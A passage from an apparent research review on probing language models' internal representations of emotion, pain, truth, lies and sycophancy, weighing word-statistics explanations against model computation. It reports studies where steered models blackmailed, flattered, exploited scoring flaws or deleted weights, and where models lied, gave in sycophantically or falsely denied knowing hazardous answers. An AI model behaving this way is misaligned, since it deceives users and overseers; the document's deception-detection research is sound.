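The small overlap between the pain and fear directions, a cosine similarity of 0.12, depends on how the directions are built, which weakens it as evidence of a specific pain representation. The method subtracts the control sentences, which include those about fear, and so removes much of what pain and fear share. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured both directions relative to neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. With averaged word vectors, the similarity rises in almost the same way, from between −0.01 and 0.05 to between 0.54 and 0.61. The language models' pain direction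 overlapped more with sadness than the word vectors' did, at 0.38 compared with 0.10 to 0.19.

### Emotions that the text never names

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write short stories on 100 topics in which a character feels a given emotion, and told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. To compute each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed some unrelated variation.

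The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated from the same prompt with Qwen2.5-7B. On topics absent from training, averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Claude has no score on these stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much its activations would add to what the words reveal.

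Banning an emotion's name from a story removes very little information about the emotion, because the emotion also changes the frequency of many other words. In one of the original stories about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The story never uses the word "desperate", but many of its words often occur near "desperate" in other texts. The static vector for "desperate" summarises those neighbours. Barenholtz could therefore classify the stories with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.80 using only the vectors of the twelve emotion names, without training on any stories.

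Suppose grief tilts a thousand words as in the earlier example, which gave an eigenvalue of 40. A tilt can't exceed 1, so "grief" and four synonyms contribute at most 5 of that 40. Banning all five words therefore leaves most of the statistical signal. The geometry of the months survived the deletion of every month pair for much the same reason.

The result also holds for text written without a ban on emotion words. Averaged word vectors had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82 on Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. When Barenholtz removed every comment containing any of 244 emotion words, about a quarter of the comments, the AUCs fell by only about 0.01. Similarly, in *From Encoding to Generation*, TF-IDF came within nine percentage points of a probe on human descriptions such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for anger.

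### Sentences with almost the same words

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors vary mainly by how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, and they expected simple embeddings to show similar structure. Their evidence that the vectors capture more than this structure comes from prompts in which the words hardly change. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great, and only the dose differs. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg, a dangerous amount, than at 1,000 mg, but only in the later layers.

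Negation followed the same pattern. In early layers, the vector for an emotion was about equally active whether or not the user felt the emotion. By the late layers, its activation had dropped almost to zero in the negated version. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't reproduce the graded scenarios. As with the mild moral pairs, the model seems to start from word associations and combine them in later layers.

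Tagliabue and colleagues responded to the lexical explanation in a later version of their paper. They tested four static embeddings and got nearly the same AUCs as Barenholtz, 0.84 to 0.88. They argue that an embedding should also reproduce the direction's other properties, in addition to separating the sentences. The directions from the main dataset and from a more rigidly worded one had a cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models, but only 0.14 to 0.30 in the embeddings. Some of that difference could be noise, because the rigid sentences differ in only one or two words, which gives an average little information.

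Their other test used 420 short conversations. Some contained insults, threats or other treatment that the model might find aversive, and others had a user who was suffering. In the language models, projections onto the pain direction were 1.03 standard deviations higher for harm aimed at the model than for the user's suffering. In the four embeddings, this difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. The researchers also rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". This changed few words but removed about half of the increase over neutral conversations.

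So the direction depends on more than vocabulary, but "pain" may not be the right name for it. Conversations in which the user had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone gave the lowest reading of all 21 types, lower even than casual chat. This may be because the researchers read the activations just before the model's reply, where the hidden state mostly predicts what the model will write. The direction makes words such as "calm" and "concern" less likely, and a reply to someone with a kidney stone is likely to be calm and concerned. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors at this position predict the emotion of the reply better than vectors at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the model's own pain from that of whoever speaks next.

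### Steering with emotion and pain

Static embeddings have no behaviour to change, so they can't serve as a baseline for steering. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then added an emotion vector to the activations at the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activity without steering predicted Claude's preferences. Adding emotion vectors also changed how often Claude used blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in a task's scoring.

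Tagliabue and colleagues added their pain vector while models continued neutral sentences such as "I put the receipts in the drawer. I feel:". At small doses, the models complained of feeling trapped or suffocated. At larger doses, they made statements like "I am a failure", and at the largest, they usually produced repetition or nonsense. The order was the same in all 25 models. Some of this would be expected even if the direction were purely lexical, because adding a vector to the last hidden state raises the probability of words whose output vectors point the same way.

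Vocabulary is a less natural explanation for the results of their next experiment, in which three sizes of Qwen 2.5 chose between buttons. The researchers first fine-tuned the models so that they would not deflect every question about pain. With the pain vector, the models pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without it. Random vectors and a fear vector of the same size had much weaker effects, and a sadness vector had an intermediate effect. The 32-billion-parameter model still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the vector had not simply broken it. The models pressed harmful buttons even when doing so was not linked to any relief, which Tagliabue and colleagues interpret more as a failure to avoid harm than as an attempt to escape pain.

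These results show that the models use the directions, but not how the directions formed. Stories about despair also describe what desperate people do, so a direction learned from word co-occurrence could influence choices as well as words. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* avoids emotional vocabulary by training models in a maze described in neutral terms. The vector for punished runs still aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively. Emotional words in pretraining could still explain that alignment, since the study concludes that the maze training drew on a representation the base model already had.

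## The truth of statements

Toxicity, moral wrongness and emotion all change which words people use, but a true statement and a false one can share a vocabulary. Take "Paris is in France", "Rome is in Italy", "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France". A linear probe on averaged word vectors gives every word a fixed score and averages the scores over the sentence. The two true statements together contain the same words as the two false ones, so

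score(Paris, France) + score(Rome, Italy) = score(Paris, Italy) + score(Rome, France).

If both true statements score above a cut-off, at least one of the false ones must too, so the probe can get at most three of the four right.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true, using eleven sets of true and false statements from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 study of how language models represent truth. A classifier that saw only words, word pairs and short character sequences scored between 0.45 and 0.65 on nine of the sets, where chance is about 0.5. It scored 0.99 and 0.97 on the other two, which compare numbers, as in "Fifty-two is larger than forty-one". The classifier can compare numbers by summing word scores, adding points for a large first number and subtracting them for a large second one.

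Garg didn't test averaged static embeddings, but for evenly matched pairs like the four above, the equation rules them out anyway.

### A second dimension for negation

Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements differ along one direction in Llama-2's hidden states, and that a probe for this direction transfers between topics. Their probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons reached 0.97 accuracy on statements about Spanish–English translations, in both the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Garg's wording classifier scored 0.49 on the same transfer, so wording can't explain the result.

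The mixture of training statements affects what a probe learns. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements can learn whether the first number is bigger rather than whether the statement is true, and it then gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The wording classifier did this and scored 0.00. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, so it had mostly learned about size. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, so it had not learned about truth either.

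Negation causes similar trouble. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts how Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, because truth takes up two dimensions. Write τ = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the hidden state that concerns truth is then roughly

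τ *t*₁ + τ*p* *t*₂.

The direction *t*₁ separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the separation along *t*₂ reverses when they do. As with Marks's XORs, a difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions. If *t*₂ is perpendicular to *t*₁ and longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true negated ones.

The product τ*p* is +1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. So *t*₂ shows whether the city is paired with the right country, which is close to what word-pair counts measure. Truth is the XOR of that match with the presence of "not". If this reading is right, word-pair counts could help explain the second dimension, but the general truth direction needs a further computation.

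More capable models seem to take that step more reliably. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes achieved an AUC above 0.5 on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Size alone doesn't guarantee success, since Marks and Tegmark's probe for cities scored 0.75 on negated statements in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.37 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Training on affirmative and negated statements together largely solves the problem, because the contributions of *t*₂ cancel. Accuracy on negated translations was then 0.96 and 0.99.

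Bao and colleagues also checked that pretraining creates the structure. On statements about animals, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 1.0, and probes on the same network with random weights had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58.

### True statements in true company

If truth has no distinctive vocabulary, something else must cause next-word training to produce a direction for it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

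Their artificial language reduces this to sequences of four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. *x* and *x′* are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and *y* and *y′* are attributes, such as "Paris". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in the sequence are correct. Otherwise both are random draws from a list of *A* attributes. No token marks a sequence as true or false.

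Suppose that a model has memorised all the facts but ignores the first pair when it predicts *y′*. The best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and to spread the rest over the list. For a long list, its average loss is

H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log *A*, where H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

A model that infers whether the sequence is true has zero loss on true sequences and a loss of log *A* on false ones, for an average of (1 − ρ) log *A*. Using the truth of the first pair therefore reduces the average loss by H(ρ). This reduction is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and 0.01 bits when 99.9% are.

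### How stored facts cancel

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer that averages over the tokens so far, followed by normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a fixed length. Each token has an input vector *e* and an output vector *u*, all perpendicular to one another. After training, the attention layer turns the first pair into the sum

−α₁ *e*(*x*) + α₂ *e*(subject of *y*) + β₁ *u*(answer to *x*) − β₂ *u*(*y*),

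where all four coefficients are positive. The subject *x* contributes its stored answer and subtracts itself. The attribute *y* contributes the subject it belongs to and also subtracts itself.

When the pair is true, the subject of *y* is *x* and the answer to *x* is *y*, so the terms cancel in pairs and leave

(α₂ − α₁) *e*(*x*) + (β₁ − β₂) *u*(*y*).

When the pair is false, the four terms involve four different vectors and none cancel, so the squared length of their sum is 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ larger than for a true pair. If all the coefficients are 1, the squared length is 4 for a false pair and 0 for a true one.

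Before normalisation, a linear probe can't use this difference in length to separate true pairs from false ones. The hidden state at *y* is a term that depends on *x* plus a term that depends on *y*, and the argument about Paris and Rome applies to any such sum. Normalisation changes this by dividing the hidden state by its length. In the simplest case, the hidden state at *y* also contains the token's own input vector and a vector for its position, each of length one. Averaging over two tokens halves the sum from the attention layer, so the squared length of the hidden state is 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. After normalisation, the component along the position vector is 1/√2 = 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones, so a probe can separate them with a cut-off between these values.

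The rescaling also improves the next prediction. When the first pair is true, the hidden state at *x′* is shorter before normalisation, so dividing by its length gives larger scores and makes the model more confident in the stored answer to *x′*. When the first pair is false, the stored answer to *x* is still in the sum and ties with the answer to *x′*, so the model is less certain.

"True" in this model means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data. A misconception that appears there more often than its correction would count as true.

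### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer transformer, including the attention and the token vectors, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty whether the first pair was true or false. The truth of the first pair became linearly decodable quite suddenly, after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model started giving the correct attribute a lower probability after a false pair. By then it had seen about a million sequences, only about 10,000 of them false. As in the simpler model, the truth of the pair was decodable only after normalisation.

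A higher ρ delayed the change but didn't prevent it, even at 0.999, which fits the shrinking reward H(ρ). At ρ = 1 there are no false sequences and nothing to gain, and the fully trained model never developed a truth direction. The simpler model did, as the theory predicts, although it had never seen a false statement. The results differ because the simpler model's attention is fixed, so the first pair always enters the hidden state at *x′*. A model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore the first pair when it is always true, so the information needed to judge that pair never reaches *x′*.

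So storing facts and normalising can produce the cancellation even when the data contains no falsehoods. The false sequences seem to make it useful for the model to keep attending to the earlier statement. It is less clear that their clustering matters, because the researchers varied how many sequences were false but always gave both pairs in a sequence the same truth value. A useful control would keep 1% of attributes false but place them independently. If a truth direction still appeared in a fully trained model, clustering wouldn't be necessary for it.

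### From toy sequences to language models

The same pattern appears in small transformers trained on English sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 25 most frequent relations from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims, and made false versions by swapping in another attribute from the same relation. They joined two true or two false sentences for each training example and trained models with two, five or nine layers, again with ρ = 0.99. The models memorised the facts quickly and later came to separate true from false almost perfectly in the last layer. The truth direction in large models is remarkable because different relations share it. But each of these small models learned only one relation, such as where people work, so whether different relations would share one direction in them is an open question.

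In one test, the pretrained model Llama-3-8B was given either two true or two false sentences of the same kind, then asked which language a person speaks. The false sentences reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. The hypothesis predicts a drop, but the model could also have been continuing the pattern of wrong answers in the prompt. A second result shows that the model uses the truth direction here. Adding the difference between the mean hidden states for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

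Training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B make it possible to study the timing. Each test prompt contained four CounterFact statements, and the probe used the model's activations to predict whether the statements before the last one were true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
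| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The probe improves gradually as the model learns more facts, with no sudden second phase, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that the separation in Pythia builds up over many layers, with no sign that normalisation creates it. They present their mechanism as one possible way for a truth direction to form, and the Pythia results suggest that it forms differently in large models.

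The table supports the prediction that truth becomes decodable later than concepts with their own vocabulary. The truth probe's AUC passed 0.70 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. In OLMo-2 1B, probes for morally loaded words and for sentiment had reached an accuracy of 0.70 by step 2,000. A step covers about 2 million tokens in both models. The comparison is rough because the models, measures and test difficulty all differ, but the gap is large.

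### What the corpus count measures

The hypothesis is about ordinary text, and Ravfogel and colleagues tested it by counting events in MAVEN-FACT, a corpus in which annotators labeled whether each event in an article happened. They kept the 71,274 events in the training set labeled "certain", of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If certain-false events were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same article were both certain-false would be 0.0209² = 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.00090, about twice as high.

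The events are so rare that even this seemingly large ratio gives little information about the next one. The right measure is mutual information, the PMI averaged over all combinations of labels.

| Labels of the two events | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both certain-false | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| One of each | 0.0400 | 0.0409 |
| Both certain-true | 0.9591 | 0.9586 |

This comes to about 0.0003 bits per pair. In the artificial four-token language with the same share of false sequences, knowing the truth of the first pair saves H(0.979), or 0.15 bits, about 500 times as much. The corresponding correlations are 0.02 in MAVEN-FACT and nearly 1 in the artificial language. Evidence adds up over an article, but an article contains only about 24 labelled events on average, and 24 times 0.0003 bits is 0.007 bits, a twentieth of the saving in the artificial language.

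A more basic problem is that the label records how a text presents an event, not whether the text is true. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told the annotators of *MAVEN-FACT* to judge from the text alone. An event is certain-false if the text presents it as not having happened, usually with expressions such as "did not" or "prevent". In one example, a train driver applies the brakes but is "unable to stop in time". The event "stop" is certain-false, yet the sentence may be accurate.

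The count therefore measures how non-events cluster in articles, and they can cluster for reasons unrelated to honesty. For example, one "not" can cover two verbs, and an article about a cancelled expedition will list several things that never happened. The documents are also a poor source of falsehoods because they come from Wikipedia, as Wang, Wang and colleagues explain in *MAVEN* (2020), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles.

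So the count doesn't test the hypothesis, which remains plausible for forums and propaganda sites, where one false claim often accompanies another. A test would need documents in which fact-checkers have judged several separate claims. Researchers could then calculate the mutual information between the truth of one claim and that of the next, and compare it across kinds of source.

### Style as a sign of a truthful source

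In an older proposal, from 2024, Nitish Joshi and colleagues suggested that language models learn to imitate different kinds of writer, or personas, some of whom are more truthful than others. As Ravfogel and colleagues describe the idea, the formal style of an encyclopedia signals a more truthful persona than the casual style of a social media post. If so, more and less truthful personas use many words at different frequencies. The theory of static embeddings then applies directly, and averaged word vectors should be able to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

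The two accounts share the assumption that truthfulness persists within a text, but differ in how a model detects it. In the persona account, the model can recognise an unreliable writer from style before reading any claim it could check. The four-token language has no style, so the model has to compare the claim with what it has memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues show that this comparison is enough in principle, but we can't tell from their experiments how much a model trained on real text relies on style.

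Style can't explain the probes' results on statements about cities or translations, since the true and false versions have the same form, but it might still influence what a truth probe responds to in longer texts. Klein's method of editing only a nuisance variable would be a good way to test this. If researchers rewrote the same false claim as an encyclopedia entry and as a forum post, a probe that relied on the persona would score the encyclopedia version higher.

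### Unfamiliar wording

Misspelling a word in a statement doesn't change whether it is true, but it may make the model's truth direction disappear. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four datasets by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels. They trained and tested a new probe on each version, so a low score means that the probe found little separation between true and false statements in that version. Most studies of transfer test an existing probe on new text, where a low score may only mean that the direction has changed.

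The researchers measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives the words of a text a low probability. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple true-or-false statements, and the AUC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of this decline for linear probes on several models. MMLU is a large set of exam questions, which the researchers combined with right or wrong answers.

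| Model | Simple statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −3.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −1.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a standardized slope with a single predictor can't exceed 1 in size, so the units are unclear. Comparing slopes between models is also risky. A better model usually has lower perplexity on every version of a text, so the same loss of AUC occurs over a smaller range of perplexity and gives a steeper slope. This could partly explain why the largest model looks the most fragile. The flat lines for Gemma may not show robustness either, because a probe that already fails on the original statements can't get much worse. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, because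 its AUC started at only 0.59.

Perplexity is a property of the model, but for one model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, the researchers also counted how often the six-token sequences in each version of the simple statements occur in Dolma, its public training corpus. Versions with more common sequences had lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69), and a non-linear probe separated true from false better on them. So a corpus statistic predicts how decodable truth is, but it measures how familiar the wording is and is unrelated to whether the statement is true.

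Familiarity doesn't fully explain the decline in AUC. Translation barely changed the perplexity of the statements for Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the AUC considerably. MMLU subjects with more familiar wording weren't consistently more robust, and the decline was no less steep on questions the model had answered correctly. Some alterations may also remove information. Five typing errors in a short sentence can make a name unrecognisable, and a single one can turn "Iran" into "Iraq".

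Negation did not affect the AUC of either the linear or the non-linear probes. This is compatible with the failures that Bao and colleagues found, because their probes were trained on affirmative statements and these probes were trained on negated ones. Information about truth is present for both kinds of statement, but it lies along different directions.

The contrast between negation and typing errors fits the idea that truth probes depend on the model recalling facts. "Paris is not in France" still names the city and the country clearly, so the model can recall how they are related. If a misspelling prevents that recall, the model has nothing to compare the statement with, and true and false statements look alike. The persona account explains less here. A style that suggests an unreliable writer would lower the scores of true and false statements together, and a newly trained probe could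 correct for this by moving its cut-off. Researchers could test the recall explanation by also asking the model to complete each altered statement. The probe should still work where the model can supply the missing city or country.

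## Lying and sycophancy

A truth probe compares a statement with what the model has learned about the world, but a lie detector has to compare it with what the speaker believes. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, give the example of someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth but writes the opposite to seem informed. This writer is being deceptive even though the sentence is true, whereas someone who makes an honest mistake is sincere even though the sentence is false.

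As a substitute for a language model's belief, researchers usually use the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital is therefore wrong but not lying. Sycophancy counts as lying if the model gives up its usual answer to agree with the user.

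### Which words lies change

Lies and flattery appear in training text in several ways. Novels and court reports describe liars, using words like "betrayed" and "accused". Scammers and propagandists write lies without labelling them. Fictional characters deceive one another in dialogue, and flatterers praise people and agree with them. The corpus theories predict a direction for each pattern that is common and distinctive enough, but give no reason for these directions to coincide.

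A short calculation shows what this means for transfer. Suppose one kind of lie changes the frequency of word *i* from P(*i*) to P(*i*)(1 + *a*ᵢ), and another kind changes it to P(*i*)(1 + *b*ᵢ). A word-counting probe trained on the first kind gives word *i* a weight of roughly *a*ᵢ. On the second kind, lies then outscore honest texts by an average of

Σᵢ P(*i*) *a*ᵢ *b*ᵢ

per word. This is zero if the two kinds affect different words, and negative if they mostly push the same words in opposite directions. In the second case the probe scores below chance.

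Unlabelled lies should have the weakest direction, because a successful liar writes what an honest person would write. Studies of human liars support this. Velutharambath and colleagues had people argue for a statement and recorded whether they believed it. In all three of their German and English corpora, the usual cues, such as vague wording and fewer first-person pronouns, had negligible correlations with lying, and classifiers performed near chance. These were low-stakes lies, which may be harder to spot than lies told by a defendant. But *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combined 14 datasets of reviews, testimony, opinions and game messages, and classifiers trained on one generally did poorly on others.

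Lies are also uncommon. Even in Diplomacy, a board game built around betrayal, players marked only 5.1% of their messages as lies. If half of the messages were lies, they could produce the same eigenvalue with less than half the change in word frequencies, according to the earlier formula for rare concepts.

On the persona account of truth, different falsehoods may share a direction because the model associates them with unreliable writers. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) tested this by training small transformers on equations from four artificial authors. In one version, two authors were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In the other, each author was right about a different set of operators. The researchers trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be right, then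 tested them on the other half. The probes did better when each author's reliability was consistent across operators. This is direct evidence that the structure of a corpus affects how general a truth direction is. Real liars are harder to group because they tell the truth most of the time.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured transfer between many kinds of untruth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected true and false statements of five types:

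- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the matching honest replies, the user favoured the model's original answer. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model in the prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies.

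| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| All truth types except ethical | Sycophantic lies | 0.62 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | About as high as the best single-set probe |

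The expectation-inverted labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that had learned only literal truth from them would score close to 0 on the five truth types. A probe that had learned something unrelated would score 0.5. The score of 0.28 lies between these, so the probe seems to have learned some literal truth with the wrong sign.

Ying and colleagues could predict almost all of the transfer scores from the angles between probes (R² = 0.98). They used a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the test data varies. For two probes *a* and *b* and a covariance matrix Σ, it is

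cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √( *a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b* ).

Ordinary cosine similarity gave an R² of only 0.56. They leave the reason for the close fit open, but simple statistics may account for most of it. If scores are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ in both classes, and *b* is the best linear probe for the test data, then

AUC(*a*) = Φ( cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) × Φ⁻¹(AUC(*b*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *b* scores 0.95, a probe with a similarity of 0.5 to it scores 0.79, and one with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.57. The similarity is therefore a useful way to describe transfer, but it doesn't explain why sycophancy lies along a different direction from the truth types.

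The joint probe's success is also weaker evidence for a common direction than it seems, because if every kind of lie had its own direction, the sum of those directions would detect all of them too. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because steering Llama-8B along the general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased it.

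### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Probes trained on the four non-ethical truth types transferred better to sycophancy in base models than in the corresponding chat models. The AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but after post-training it was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop only when the researchers increased the penalty on large probe weights.

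Pretraining therefore leaves some overlap between giving in to a user and stating a falsehood. This is plausible, since a wrong answer is false regardless of who asked for it. Post-training increases the separation between the two, but most of it already exists in the base model, where the score of 0.74 is far below the scores of above 0.95 within each set.

The corpus theories can accommodate the change if the corpus includes post-training data. Assistant training contains many conversations in which agreeing with the user earns approval, so agreement may develop different typical continuations from false statements. Nobody has counted these continuations, and post-training also changes the model in ways unrelated to sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that the new geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their comparison shows only that the two changes occur together.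 A good test would be to train probes on checkpoints throughout post-training, then do the same for a post-training run without the agreeable conversations.

### What word counts reveal about sycophancy

Other sycophancy datasets contain obvious verbal cues. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user objects. Sycophantic replies contain phrases like "You are absolutely right to challenge me", while non-sycophantic replies contain phrases like "I understand you disagree". The researchers also shortened each reply to the part that best showed whether the model had given in, which concentrates these cues.

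| Model and kind of sycophancy | Word counts (TF-IDF) | Probe trained on the same kind | Probe trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The study concludes that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy similarly and Llama represents them differently. But a word-count classifier did at least as well as every transferred probe, so Gemma may simply use the same phrases when it gives in on facts and on opinions, while Llama uses different ones. Training the word-count classifier on one kind of sycophancy and testing it on the other would help settle this.

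Ying and colleagues' set is much harder to classify by counting words, because the assistant agrees with the user in both halves and the replies differ only in the letter of the chosen answer. A probe must detect whether the model would have chosen that letter on its own, which depends on the question and the model's knowledge. An AUC above 0.95 on this set therefore suggests that the model computes something about its own answer. We shouldn't expect a probe to transfer between the two datasets, because "sycophancy" refers to a shift in vocabulary in the other one and to a mismatch between the reply and the model's own answer in this one.

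### Sixteen kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained deception probes on identical statements that follow an honest or a dishonest instruction, as Bajwa and Poesio did. They trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%.

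They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and forgery, and for seven harmless controls, such as joking and role-play. Correlations between the probes' scores produced five clusters, four of deception and one of the controls. Evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed the tightest cluster, with an average correlation of 0.85. Six other kinds, including bluffs and overt lies, formed a looser cluster (0.53), and backstabbing, hoaxes and pretense formed a third (0.59). Counterfeiting was in a cluster by itself.

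On ten test sets, a probe with generic instructions had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. Their choices still reflected more than luck, since the best probe on half of a test set also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Probes trained directly on a test set's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the information was almost always present.

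Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive. But the two training examples in a pair have identical statements, so the probe can learn only how the instruction changes the hidden states. That change may reflect the instruction's vocabulary as well as its purpose. Using several differently worded instructions for each kind of deception would show whether the clusters depend on wording.

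### False denials of knowledge

The worst failures of transfer occur when models falsely deny knowing something. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from a dataset called DolusChat and tested them on four kinds of lie by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows results for logistic regression probes at two depths in the network. The last column gives the AUC of a probe trained on the test set's own kind of lie, using activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

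| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false claim about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Neither more complex probes nor training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations solved the problem. The mixture wasn't the best option on any test set.

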